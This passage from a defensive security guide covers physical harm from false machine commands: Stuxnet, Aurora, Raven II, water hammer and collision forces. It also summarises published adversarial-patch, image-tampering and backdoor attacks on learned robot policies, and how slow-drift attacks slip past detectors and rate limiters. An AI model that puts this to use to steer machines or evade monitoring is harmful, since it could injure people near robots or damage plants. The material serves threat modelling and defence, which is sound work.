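
and the peak force is v × √(9.2 × 25,000), or about 480 N for every metre per second.

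| Speed at contact | Peak force on the chest | Within the 280 N limit for an impact? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 120 N | Yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 240 N | Yes |
| 1.0 m/s | 480 N | No |

The limiting speed is about 0.58 m/s. If a false command accelerates the arm at 10 m/s², the arm goes from 0.25 to 1.0 m/s in 75 ms and travels less than 5 cm in that time. People usually need at least 200 ms to react to something they see.

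A trapped hand is in more danger than a free one. A free hand can be modelled as a 0.6 kg mass behind a spring of 75 N/mm, so the same arm moving at 0.25 m/s pushes it away with a peak force of about 52 N. If a table behind the hand stops it from moving, the effective mass is the arm's full 12 kg, and the peak rises to about 237 N. The position controller then keeps pressing. With a controller stiffness of 10 N/mm, a target 16 mm beyond the point of first contact produces a sustained force of 140 N. The earlier drift of 0.5 mm a step, at 20 steps a second, moves the target that far in 1.6 seconds.

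These figures are for a blunt surface. A screwdriver or a sheet-metal edge can exceed the pressure limit at a much lower force, and a command can turn the tool toward the person without changing the arm's speed.

### Pressure surges in pipes

When a valve shuts, the water behind it has to stop. If it shuts fast, the pressure rises by

Δp = ρ · a · Δv,

where ρ is the density, a the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe, and Δv the change in flow speed. This is the collision formula again, because ρ·a equals the square root of density times stiffness.

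Suppose the inlet pipe of the tank in the earlier example is 600 m long and carries the steady 4 litres a second through a cross-section of 20 cm², so the water moves at 2 m/s. With a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 1,200 m/s, a sudden closure raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, or 24 bar. A pipe rated for 16 bar may burst, even though closing the valve is an ordinary command and the tank's level hardly changes.

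A closure is fast if it takes less time than a pressure wave needs to travel to the far end of the pipe and back. That time is 2L/a, or one second for a 600 m pipe, and any quicker closure produces the full surge. Reducing the flow steadily over ten seconds produces about a tenth of it. The surges from many short closures can still add up if the closures are timed to match the returning waves, so the interval between commands matters too.

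### Rotating machines and Stuxnet

A rotor is never perfectly balanced, so it pushes on its bearings once per turn. At certain speeds, called critical speeds, the frequency of these pushes matches a natural frequency of the shaft, and the vibration grows by the same factor of 1/(2ζ) as in the arm. Operators accelerate through critical speeds quickly to keep the vibration from building up. A false set point lets it build up if it holds the machine at a critical speed or takes it through one slowly and repeatedly. Overspeed also does harm, because the stress in a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed.

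The Stuxnet worm attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran by sending speed commands to their drives. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) reconstructed the commands from the worm's code. The worm set drives that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, then returned them to 1,064 Hz. About 27 days later, it set them to 2 Hz for 50 minutes and again returned them to 1,064 Hz. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz raises the stress in the rotor by about 76%. Slowing to 2 Hz and speeding up again takes a long rotor through its critical speeds twice. The changes were so brief and far apart that an operator who looked only at average speed would have noticed little.

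Stuxnet's commands are well established because anyone with the code can check them, but the damage they did is less certain. Estimates of around a thousand lost centrifuges rest mainly on inspectors' counts of machines the plant removed, and some of those were ordinary breakdowns.

### Breakers closed out of phase

A generator on a grid turns in step with it. If a breaker disconnects the generator, the engine or turbine keeps driving it, with nothing to absorb the power, and it speeds up. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from the American power industry's research institute, gives the rate as

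df/dt = (P_M − P_E) · f_N / (2 · S_N · H).

P_M is the mechanical power going in, P_E the electrical power going out, f_N the grid frequency and S_N the machine's rated power. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotor could supply the rated power. In EPRI's example, an 800 MVA generator with H = 5 s loses 400 MW of load, and its frequency rises by 3 Hz per second.

After t seconds, the generator's voltage is therefore ½ × 3 × 360° × t² ahead of the grid's, which is 34° after a quarter of a second. A small generator at full load, with H = 1 s, gains 30 Hz per second and gets almost a full turn ahead in the same quarter of a second.

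If the breaker closes again at angle θ, the voltage across it is 2V·sin(θ/2), which is twice the normal voltage V at 180°. If the normal voltage would drive 2.5 times the rated current through the impedance in the path, closing at 34° drives about 1.5 times the rated current, and closing at 180° drives five times. The current produces a torque that wrenches the rotor towards the grid's angle, and the shaft and its couplings have to carry that torque.

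In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory repeatedly opened the breaker between a generator and the grid and closed it out of step, until the generator broke. The generator was a 2.25 MW diesel set, according to INCIBE's *Aurora vulnerability* (2019). Waltman, in *Aurora*, says it weighed 27 tons and the test lasted three minutes.

The physical result is well established. The test was filmed, the Department of Homeland Security released about 840 pages of documents in 2014, and Perry Pederson, who directed the programme, defended the test in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014). Control Global's *18 years later* also reports an earlier test, in 2006, in which the laboratory damaged a small motor in the same way.

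People still disagree about what the test shows about attackers. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* describes malicious code running on the computer that controlled the generator, while Control Global maintains that the team used the relays' existing settings and wrote no code. Pederson calls the hack "fairly trivial", but only for someone with an engineering background and access to substation equipment. The test shows what happens to a generator once somebody controls the breaker, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to gain that control.

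Ordinary protection may not react in time. Zeller (2011) estimated in *Myth or Reality* that a generator's usual protective functions take about 15 cycles of the grid, or a quarter of a second at 60 Hz, to act and block reclosing. The delay is deliberate, because a relay that tripped on every flicker would disconnect generators needlessly. Some functions respond to signs that come too late, such as an overcurrent that appears only after the breaker has closed. The check that compares the voltages on either side of the generator's own breaker may also miss a separation further out on the network, because those two voltages still match.

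Faults cause the same damage without an attacker. The IEEE power society's relaying committee (PES PSRC) reports a growing number of out-of-phase closings that damaged generators and transformers. *A Tale of Two Out of Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes how a commissioning crew misread one such closing. After a generator tripped, the crew found a mistake in its governor code and blamed the electrical disturbance on a breaker whose closing time had drifted. They did not consider that the breaker might have closed 180° out of phase, and on 7 December 2021 they went ahead with another synchronisation test. A crew could easily misdiagnose an attacker's first attempt in the same way.

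### The Raven II experiments

Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon can control over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues placed a computer between the console and the robot and tampered with the traffic while students moved rubber blocks on a pegboard. The experiment involved no patients or surgeons. The attacker needed access to the network and, for some attacks, knowledge of the message format.

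Dropping or reordering messages made the robot's arms jerk. When 90% of messages were randomly dropped, the robot was almost unusable for small movements. Delays made the task much slower. Three participants took 33 to 65 seconds without a delay and 72 to 745 seconds with one. Bonaci and colleagues report that times rose by a factor of five on average, but the times they list for these three participants give a factor of nearly seven.

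Changing the content of the messages had more varied effects. A single altered message was enough to disrupt the task if it changed whether the gripper was open or closed. Small changes of position were the hardest to notice. Participants adjusted within 1 to 1.5 seconds even when the attack inverted both arms completely, but random combinations of changes led them to drop blocks, leave the permitted workspace or press the emergency stop. A second of adjustment is harmless on a pegboard, but during surgery the instrument may be inside a patient while the surgeon adjusts.

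To protect against abrupt commands, the robot limited its motor currents, and its software triggered an emergency stop if a command would have moved it too fast or into a forbidden position. Bonaci and colleagues used the emergency stop to attack the robot. A single message commanding an excessive movement halted it, and repeating the message kept anyone from restarting it properly. The safety function worked as intended, but the attack would have made the operation impossible. Authentication would have prevented the robot from accepting commands from any sender, but the problem is more general, because any defence that stops a machine on a suspicious command gives an attacker a way to stop it.

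### Harm without a sudden movement

Some processes are dangerous when a necessary command doesn't arrive. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack that left a German steel mill unable to shut down a blast furnace. They also quote a manager at the robot maker FANUC, who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute.

Small inaccuracies in a robot's movements can damage the products it makes. Quarta and colleagues broke into the controller of an ABB IRB140, a six-joint industrial arm, over the network and without a valid password. When they halved one gain in the first joint's control loop and had the arm draw a straight line, its path shifted by less than 2 mm. That may be enough to ruin a machined part, and a slightly misplaced weld in a car body may not fail until years later. TrendAI's *Rogue Robots* describes a 3D-printed drone rotor that broke because researchers had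 introduced an almost invisible defect.

Operators may also see false information. In a second experiment, Quarta and colleagues changed the arm's hand-held control panel to show "motors off" while the motors were on, which could lead someone to walk up to a live robot. In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) degraded the work of seven robots from six manufacturers while the supervisory system received data showing normal operation. In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues found that attacks that deviate slowly from the intended path are the hardest to detect.

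Both groups ran real attacks on software, but the evidence that an attack can destroy a robot arm is weaker. Quarta and colleagues prepared calibration values meant to drive the joints past their mechanical limits. Instead of starting the robot, they showed the values to a technician, who confirmed that they would destroy it. His judgement is plausible, but nobody tested it.

Motors can also overheat with no visible movement. Munteanu and colleagues added a fast vibration to a paddle's motor command. The paddle's inertia filtered it out, so the motion looked the same, while the motor dissipated more energy. For the joint with an inertia J of 0.5 kg·m², an alternating torque τ of 5 N·m at a frequency F of 100 Hz moves it by only

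τ / (J · (2πF)²) = 0.000025 rad,

although the current for those 5 N·m heats the windings the whole time. They expected the heat to damage the motor in the long run but did not run the experiment that far.

### Attacks, faults and allegations since 2025

In April 2025, intruders sent a command that fully opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 extra litres of water a second for roughly four hours. Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. Nobody was hurt, because the river could carry far more water, but the same command at a dam above a campsite could have endangered people.

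Much of what circulates about humanoid robots is court claims and videos of machines thrashing about, usually without a confirmed cause. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoids, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company rejected his claims. Even if true, they describe a fault, not an attack. Defenders can still learn from such cases, since a motor produces the same force whatever the reason for the command, but the cases don't show how often attackers succeed.

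### Writing down which commands are harmful

A defender working with a machine's operator and someone who knows its mechanics can work out which commands are harmful in an afternoon or two.

1. List every command the machine accepts, with its units and range. Include "stop", "hold" and silence, and also the settings that change how it carries out commands, such as gains, calibration values and speed limits.
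2. For each command, describe the worst ordinary situation in which it could arrive: a hand under the gripper, a full pipe, a generator at full load.
3. Write down the physical limit that would be exceeded first, in newtons, bar, degrees or millimetres of tolerance, and where the figure comes from.
4. Calculate how large the command has to be to reach that limit, and how long it takes. Do this once for the largest jump the machine accepts and once for the smallest steady error that would still do harm.
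5. Subtract the time the machine needs to reach a safe state. What remains is the time a defence has to notice the command and respond.

The safety settings should come from the machine itself, not its manual, because users may have changed the defaults. Quarta and colleagues surveyed robot users, and 60% of the 20 who answered had customised the default safety measures.

Suppose the arm with 12 kg of effective mass is moving at 0.5 m/s toward a hand resting on the table 100 mm ahead. At that speed, it reaches the hand in 200 ms. Braking at 5 m/s² stops it in 100 ms over 25 mm, so it has to start braking within 150 ms to avoid contact. A policy that sends 50 commands a second can send only seven commands in that time. If the policy executes one-second action chunks to the end, the arm can hit the hand before the policy processes another image.

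| Machine and command | What goes wrong | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Valve on the 600 m pipe shuts in under 1 s | 24 bar surge | None once the valve has shut |
| Breaker opens and recloses out of phase | Torque on the generator shaft | About 0.25 s or less |
| Arm moves at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 100 mm away | Crushed hand | 0.2 s |
| Humanoid's body lurches forward at 0.5 m/s | Fall | About 0.7 s |
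| Target drifts 0.5 mm a step into a trapped hand | Lasting force above 140 N | 1.6 s after first touch |
| Joint gain halved | Path error of up to 2 mm | The first workpiece |
| Fast vibration added to a motor command | Overheated windings | Minutes or longer, depending on the motor |

An operator watching a screen can realistically deal with only the last two rows, and only if the screen shows the actual state of the process. Even a perfect detector can't prevent the surge from the valve if it reads pressure, because the surge is already under way by the time the pressure rises. The protection has to act on the command before the valve moves, or the valve has to be physically unable to shut fast enough to cause a surge.

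## Deciding which attacks the system must withstand

No defence works against an attacker who controls every part of a machine. If the sensors, the controller and the safety system all send false values, nobody can tell that anything is wrong. A defender therefore has to decide which kinds of attacker access to plan for. To do this, the defender follows the control loop, marks each place where false values can get in, and checks which later parts would still work properly.

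### Six ways into the loop

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change | How long it lasts | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | A moment near the machine, or an item that ends up in front of it | What the cameras see | Until someone removes the object | Limits on commands, sensors other than the camera |
| Sensors | Contact with the sensor, a transmitter within range, or a dishonest supplier | A reading or image at its source | While the transmitter runs, or permanently | Other sensors, a model of the plant |
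| Network | A login or device on the site's network, or on the route to a cloud server | Readings, images, instructions, set points | As long as the connection lasts | Message authentication, limits in the local controller |
| Training data | A place in the supply of demonstrations or ready-made models | How the policy responds to chosen situations | Until someone retrains the policy | Anything after the policy |
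| Controller parameters | An engineering or service account, or a software flaw | Gains, calibration, limits, the program itself | Until someone reloads a clean copy | A separate safety controller, mechanical limits |
| Link to the actuator | The last cable or network segment | The command itself | As long as the connection lasts | Limits in the drive, relief valves, mechanical stops |

The last column largely determines how much a break-in matters. A false image has to get through the policy, the trajectory generator and the arm's own limits, while a false command on the final cable is constrained only by the limits in the drive and the plant.

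Encryption and passwords stop only some attacks. They don't help when a camera photographs a misleading object or a policy has been trained on poisoned demonstrations, because the images and commands still come from the legitimate source. SilentDrift, for example, is a backdoor that makes a policy drift smoothly off course.

Robots that run their policy on a cloud server have to protect their camera images over a longer route. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could alter the images in a third-party camera, in the robot's memory or on the public Wi-Fi that carries them to the server.

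Controller parameters need a separate check, because an attacker who raises a speed limit also removes the protection that other rows rely on.

### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

Teixeira and colleagues describe an attacker by three quantities. Knowledge is what the attacker knows beforehand about the plant, controller and detector. Disclosure is the data the attacker can read during the attack, and disruption is what the attacker can alter or block. An eavesdropper has only disclosure, so it can't affect the plant directly, but it may be collecting data for a later attack.

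Researchers tried four attacks on a laboratory plant of four connected water tanks with two pumps, controlled over a wireless network. A detector raised an alarm when the residual, the difference between measured and predicted outputs, passed a threshold.

| Attack | Knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking messages | None | None | 90% of readings from both sensors | No alarm, no significant change in the tanks |
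| Replaying old readings | Enough of the layout to choose the tank | One sensor | The same sensor, and a tap opened by hand | Tank emptied, no alarm |
| Commands that cancel out at the sensors | An exact model of the plant | None | Both pumps | Tank empty after about 25 s, alarm only afterwards |
| Gradual bias | How the loop and detector settle under a constant error | None | One pump and one sensor | Overflow after about 155 s, no alarm |

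Two of the three harmful attacks read no data while they ran, so encryption that only keeps traffic secret would not have stopped them. Authentication could have, because it lets the receiver reject altered messages. The gradual bias is the most worrying of the four attacks because it needed neither an exact model nor control of every pump, and the attacker could remove it afterwards and let the tanks return to normal.

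These results depend on the plant and the detector. Blocking messages had little effect because tanks held at a constant level need hardly any correction, but a humanoid that loses its balance readings can fall within a second. Teixeira and colleagues also chose part of the alarm threshold for illustration, and a tighter threshold might have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

### Four patterns in time

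Knowledge, disclosure and disruption don't describe how an attack is spread over time. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies this for learned controllers. The attacker knows the policy and alters its commands on the way to the actuators. One version of the attack limits how much the commands can change at each step. The other limits the total change over several steps and looks ahead, using an approximate model of the plant, to decide when to make the changes. With the same resources, the second version did significantly more harm in simulated control tasks.

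A threat description should therefore give the attack's timing as well as its size. Suppose a controller sends a robot the same target position 20 times a second, and an attacker shifts that target by up to 30 mm over ten seconds. The last column shows what happens if a later component limits the target's movement to 2 mm per step.

| Pattern | Error added to the target | Largest change in one step | Average error over 10 s | Largest error with the 2 mm limit |
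|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spike | 30 mm for one step | 30 mm | 0.15 mm | 2 mm |
| Intermittent burst | 30 mm for five steps, every 2 s | 30 mm | 3.75 mm | 10 mm |
| Constant offset | 30 mm throughout | 30 mm | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Slow drift | 0.15 mm more at every step | 0.15 mm | 15 mm | 30 mm |

The limit removes nearly all of the spike and delays the full offset by less than a second, but it has no effect on the drift. To stop an offset or a drift, the defender needs a measurement that the attacker doesn't control, or a fixed boundary that the target may not cross. A detector that waits for ten suspicious steps in a row never reacts to five-step bursts, and a system that returns control as soon as the readings look normal will return it between bursts.

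The pattern can change as it passes through the loop. For example, the one-time patch in PASA-KV left a lasting path error. It therefore helps to record the pattern separately for the value the attacker changes and for the plant.

### Altering the camera images of a learned policy

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacked three world action models in simulation. The attacker can intercept and replace camera images and query the policy, but doesn't have its weights. The attack changed each pixel by about 8 brightness steps out of 255. On LIBERO, a set of 40 manipulation tasks, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%.

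The other two models fell from about 98% to 61.5% and 66.1%, but random noise of the same strength alone reduced them to 71.0% and 75.2%. So nearly three quarters of their loss came from poor tolerance of noise in general. On a second benchmark, RoboTwin, the first model fell only from 92.1% to 84.4%, so the headline figure is a poor guide to other settings.

The attack was also too slow for a moving robot. It searches for a new change each time the policy replans, and the search took 2.6 to 31 seconds, depending on the number of queries. Li and colleagues note that their code also collected statistics, so a faster version is possible. But the main setting needs 17 passes through the network, which would take 1.2 seconds even at the 73 ms per pass reported for π0. They did not run the attack on a physical robot because they couldn't limit the consequences in advance.

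An attacker can still use a slow search by running it before the attack. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) prepared patches using full access to the weights of diffusion policies, which produce a motion by refining random noise. During the attack, an operator held down a key to overlay a patch on the camera image and push the robot in one of four directions. Four researchers acted as operators and steered the robots to targets they chose, succeeding in all 40 attempts on each of four tasks. One task used a physical wheeled robot, an iRobot Create 3, but the operators still added the patch to its camera stream digitally.

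The individual patches were much less reliable than the operators. In the simulated navigation task, a patch pushed the policy's output the intended way on only 66–70% of test images. The operators could see where the robot went and correct it, which gave the attacker a feedback loop. A defence that only makes each false command less accurate may therefore slow such an attacker without stopping the attack. A check for jerky motion may not help either, because the policy still produces smooth, executable movements. However, the patches covered a quarter of the image, which a person watching the camera feed should notice.

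### Counting safety violations instead of failed tasks

Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it breaks a safety rule, because a robot that stops halfway has failed its task but may have harmed nobody. The rules include a minimum distance between a knife and a person, a limit on the speed of the arm or its load, and a ban on touching certain objects. With full access to two policies and every camera frame, they broke the rules in about 58% of simulated runs, according to their table of nine scenarios. The table's averages are 72% for tool distance, 52% for speed and 50% for collisions, but the paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%, so the ranking of the categories is uncertain.

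They also measure how conspicuous the false commands are. "Action consistency" is the angle between successive command vectors, and a lower value means smoother motion. It misses a command that points the same way as the last one but is ten times larger, because the angle between them is zero. "Action deviation" compares how far the attacked and the clean commands lie from the average command in the data set, allowing for the normal spread. If the average command is zero, 0.2 and −0.2 are equally far from it, so this measure can miss a reversed movement. Two measures from the earlier list, the largest step change and the command deviation, would reveal these cases.

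The attack on ACT, one of the two policies, caused a rule violation in half the runs on average even though both measures stayed low, so smooth commands are weak evidence of safety.

An attacker may not need to alter every frame. In one scenario, an attack on all frames succeeded every time, and so did a sparse attack on selected frames, about one in three. Sparse attacks at fixed intervals succeeded less often but kept the commands closer to normal. A defence that inspects only occasional frames could therefore miss many of the altered ones.

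The attack's success rate on ACT was 0.5 when the attacker had the weights. It fell to 0.1 when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a substitute model, which was no better than pushing the commands in random directions. Li and colleagues did far better without the weights, but their attacker could query the real policy at every replan. Since researchers call both situations "black-box", a threat table should specify whether the attacker can query the real policy or only a similar one.

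Huang and colleagues applied the attack to recorded sequences, then replayed them on a physical UR3 arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the attack made the arm approach a nearby person. The trials show that the arm will carry out such commands, but they do not show that the attack works while the robot reacts to live images.

### Objects placed in the scene

Physical objects have worked better on real robots than the digital results might suggest. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed an 18 cm square patch and placed it in the workspace of a ROKAE arm run by OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The patch faced the overhead camera almost directly, and the team doesn't report how well it works at an angle.

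In one study, the attacker needs some of the model's internal data but sees only the start of a run. In simulation, 73–91% of runs failed when the attacker saw 30 frames, and 33–83% failed when it saw 10. These rates include runs that would have failed without an attack. Compressing or blurring the images lowered the average failure rate only from 81% to about 80%.

At OpenVLA's speed of about 6 Hz, 30 frames take five seconds, but preparing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and many tasks would be over by then. A more realistic attacker would film the start of a repetitive job and return later with a printed patch. In simulation, the patch immediately changed the direction of motion, mostly by 30 to 60 degrees, so a check on sudden changes might catch it.

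Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked two VLAs, π0 and RDT, with a patterned sphere 3 cm in radius, using only the models' outputs and about a week of computing. Placed at random in the workspace, the sphere lowered average success by 31–40% over 13 simulated tasks. They report that just over 80% of the effect carried over to a real dual-arm robot. Because one sphere worked across several tasks and both models, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the robot will be doing.

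Other attacks make the robot do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes images that cause a VLA to stop acting, whatever instruction it receives. In benchmark tests on three models, the attack had an average success rate of 76.2%. A rate limit doesn't catch this attack because a frozen policy produces no jumps. Whether freezing is dangerous depends on what the machine was holding or heating when it stopped.

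The attacks compare as follows on the three quantities.

| Attack | Knowledge | Disclosure during the run | Disruption | Shown on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None required | Images and answers from the policy | Image at each replan, digitally | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Weights | Images | All or some images, digitally | Only as a replay on an arm |
| Yin and colleagues | Weights | The robot's movements | Images while a key is down, digitally | Yes, a wheeled robot |
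| Wang and colleagues | Some model internals | The first 10–40 frames | One printed patch | Yes, an arm |
| Yang and colleagues | Model outputs, gathered beforehand | None | One sphere | Yes, a dual-arm robot |

### Setting priorities for a warehouse arm

Reported attacks on physical machines are too few to support probabilities, so it is more sensible to set priorities by harm and access:

- Priority 1: the attack could injure someone before any untouched component or person steps in, and the attacker needs only one kind of access to the site.
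- Priority 2: the harm is similar, but the attacker needs several kinds of access, or an untouched component limits the harm.
- Priority 3: the attack stops work or wastes material, and staff would notice and correct it within a shift.

For example, an arm might move items from bins to boxes beside human packers. A VLA on a server in the building receives images from two cameras and sends the arm changes in position 20 times a second. The arm's safety controller limits its speed to 0.25 m/s and stops it at the edge of its workspace, but doesn't measure force.

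| Threat | Access | Time pattern | Worst result | What still works | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned object in view | Leaving an item near the arm | Constant offset | Arm presses on a trapped hand | Speed and workspace limits | 1 |
| Small error added to every command | One network login | Slow drift | Arm presses on a trapped hand | Speed and workspace limits | 1 |
| Speed and workspace limits changed | One service account | Constant offset | Collision at full speed | Nothing | 1 |
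| Live steering through altered images | Network login and the policy's weights | Bursts | Arm goes where the attacker wants | Speed and workspace limits | 2 |
| Poisoned demonstrations | A supplier's position and a trigger in the scene | Slow drift | Arm presses on a trapped hand | Speed and workspace limits | 2 |
| One command far from the last | One network login | Spike | Jolt, dropped item | Speed limit | 2 |
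| Frozen policy or blocked messages | Object in view or network login | Constant | Work stops | Staff see the idle arm | 3 |

The first row assumes that an object prepared on a public model also works on the site's own fine-tuned version. The published tests are inconclusive, and the 0.1 success rate with a substitute model is evidence against it. But the attack needs no login and could injure someone, so it seems right to keep it at the top unless a test on the actual policy shows that the object doesn't work.

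In four of the threats, the arm moves at a permitted speed to the wrong place. A force limit in the arm would reduce the harm from all four, while message authentication would help with only two, the small command error and the live steering. The threat of changed limits needs a separate defence, because someone with the service account could also switch off the force limit.

### Setting priorities for a dosing valve

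For example, a water plant might use a valve to add chlorine to drinking water flowing at 50 litres a second. The valve adds 1 mg per litre at 20% open and 5 mg per litre when fully open. The water then passes through a well-mixed tank of 1,000 cubic metres and should leave with between 0.5 and 2 mg of chlorine per litre. A PLC adjusts the valve using one chlorine sensor beside the injection point and rejects set points outside 0.5 to 1.5 mg per litre. Staff test the tank by hand once a day.

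The tank takes 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours, to receive its own volume of water. If the valve jumps fully open, the concentration leaving the tank after t hours is

c(t) = 5 − 4·e^(−t/5.6).

After one minute it has risen by only 0.012 mg per litre, and it takes about 1.6 hours to reach 2 mg per litre. The same calculation gives the times in the table.

| Threat | Access | Time pattern | Worst result | What still works | Priority |
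|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading drifts 1.5 mg/l too low | The sensor or one network login | Slow drift | Tank above 2 mg/l about 6 hours after the full error | Daily hand test | 1 |
| Reading drifts 0.8 mg/l too high | The sensor or one network login | Slow drift | Tank below 0.5 mg/l after about 5.5 hours | Daily hand test | 1 |
| PLC program changed | One engineering account | Any | Tank above 2 mg/l after 1.6 hours, screens look normal | Daily hand test | 1 |
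| Old readings replayed while the valve opens | Sensor traffic and the valve's link | Constant offset | Tank above 2 mg/l after 1.6 hours | Daily hand test | 2 |
| Set point changed | One operator login | Constant offset | 1.5 mg/l | Range check in the PLC | 2 |
| Messages blocked, valve holds its position | One network login | Constant | Dose doubles to 2 mg/l if the flow halves at night | Communication alarm | 2 |
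| Valve fully open for one minute | The valve's link | Spike | Extra 0.012 mg/l | The tank dilutes it | 3 |

The spike ranks lowest here because the tank averages it out, while a false reading can go unnoticed until the next hand test. A smaller valve that delivers at most 1.5 mg per litre when fully open would remove the overdosing threats at normal flow, including those that involve the PLC. Teixeira and colleagues give a related warning that oversized actuators let an attack run longer before it saturates them and becomes detectable. A smaller valve doesn't prevent underdosing, so the plant also needs a second chlorine sensor at the tank's outlet, with its own wiring and an alarm that bypasses the PLC.

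## Limiting the size and rate of commands

A smaller chlorine valve limits the dose that any command can produce. Software or a motor drive can limit other machines in the same way, and can also limit how fast a command changes. The defender doesn't need to know what the attack looks like, because the limit applies equally to commands caused by a false reading, an altered image or a programming mistake. It also applies to genuine commands, so a limit that prevents all harm may leave the machine too slow for its job.

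### Four ways to shape a command

Suppose a joint at rest accepts 1,000 velocity commands a second, and its acceleration should stay below 10 rad/s². An attacker sends a false command of 1 rad/s for 20 ms, and then the commands return to zero. In the formulas below, u(k) is the command received, y(k) is the command sent to the motor, and Δt is the time between commands, 0.001 s.

A saturation limit bounds the size of a command:

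y(k) = min(max(u(k), −M), M).

Clipping a speed command removes only the part that exceeds a set limit. A limit of 2.62 rad/s therefore lets a false command of 1 rad/s through unchanged. Lowering the limit to 0.5 rad/s halves the distance the joint moves, but it slows genuine movements that need more speed. Programmers also have to check for invalid numbers, because testing whether "not a number" exceeds the limit returns false and the value may pass through. The control library for Franka Robotics' arms, libfranka, has rejected such values with an error since at least January 2018, according to its *CHANGELOG*.

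On a machine with several joints, clipping each joint separately changes the direction of the movement. With a limit of 0.5, the command (1.0, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.2). Multiplying both numbers by 0.5 instead gives (0.5, 0.1), which slows the movement but keeps its direction.

A rate limit bounds the change from one command to the next:

y(k) = y(k−1) + min(max(u(k) − y(k−1), −rΔt), rΔt).

With r = 10 rad/s², the velocity can change by 0.01 rad/s per step. The false command raises the velocity to 0.2 rad/s in 20 ms, and the velocity takes another 20 ms to return to zero. The limiter has to compare each new command with its own last output, y(k−1). If it used the last incoming command instead, the second false command would match the first and pass in full.

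A low-pass filter moves the output a fixed fraction of the way towards each new command:

y(k) = y(k−1) + α(u(k) − y(k−1)), with α = Δt / (Δt + 1/(2πf)).

Here f is the cutoff frequency, above which the filter increasingly weakens vibrations. With f = 100 Hz, α is 0.39, so the first false command still produces a jump of 0.39 rad/s in one step, an acceleration of 390 rad/s². Franka Robotics warns that its 100 Hz filter doesn't keep commands within the arm's limits. A cutoff of 1.6 Hz would reduce the acceleration from this jump to 10 rad/s², but a jump twice as large would exceed the limit again. The filter would also delay an ordinary 1 Hz movement by about 90 ms.

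A jerk-limited trajectory generator also limits how fast the acceleration changes. At each step it does roughly the following:

1. Find the gap e between the requested velocity and the present one.
2. Choose the acceleration in the direction of e with size min(A, √(2J|e|)), where A is the acceleration limit and J the jerk limit. The square root is the largest acceleration that can still fade to zero by the time the gap closes.
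3. Move the present acceleration towards that value by no more than JΔt.
4. Add the acceleration times Δt to the velocity.

With an acceleration limit of A = 10 rad/s² and a jerk limit of J = 5,000 rad/s³, the joint reaches 1 rad/s in 102 ms, compared with 100 ms with a rate limiter alone. A much lower jerk limit protects against vibration. With J = 100 rad/s³, the acceleration takes 100 ms to build up, which is exactly one period of the arm's 10 Hz vibration in the earlier example. A load that builds up evenly over one full period leaves a lightly damped arm with almost no vibration afterwards. However, the joint then takes 200 ms to reach 1 rad/s.

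| Treatment | Peak speed in a 20 ms pulse | Largest acceleration | Distance after 20 ms pulse | Distance after 200 ms pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 rad/s | 1,000 rad/s² | 0.02 rad | 0.2 rad |
| Saturation at 0.5 rad/s | 0.5 rad/s | 500 rad/s² | 0.01 rad | 0.1 rad |
| Low-pass filter, 100 Hz | 1 rad/s | 390 rad/s² | 0.02 rad | 0.2 rad |
| Rate limit, 10 rad/s² | 0.2 rad/s | 10 rad/s² | 0.004 rad | 0.2 rad |
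| Jerk limit, 5,000 rad/s³, with the same rate limit | 0.2 rad/s | 10 rad/s² | 0.0044 rad | 0.2 rad |

These are commanded movements, and a real joint follows them with some delay. The filter doesn't reduce the distance, because it spreads the pulse over a longer time without removing any of it. The jerk-limited joint moves slightly further than the rate-limited one because it needs 4 ms to change from full acceleration to full braking.

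### Why longer attacks get through

The rate limiter reduces the distance the joint moves from 0.02 to 0.004 rad for the 20 ms pulse but doesn't change it for the 200 ms pulse. In the longer pulse, the joint takes 100 ms to reach 1 rad/s, so it moves 0.05 rad less in that time than it would without the limiter. When the false command ends, the joint takes another 100 ms to stop and moves an extra 0.05 rad.

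With an acceleration limit r, a false velocity command v lasting for time T moves the joint by rT² if T is shorter than v/r, and by vT otherwise. In the example, v/r is 100 ms. A 50 ms pulse therefore moves the joint 0.025 rad, compared with 0.05 rad without the limit, but the limit does not reduce the distance for pulses of 100 ms or longer.

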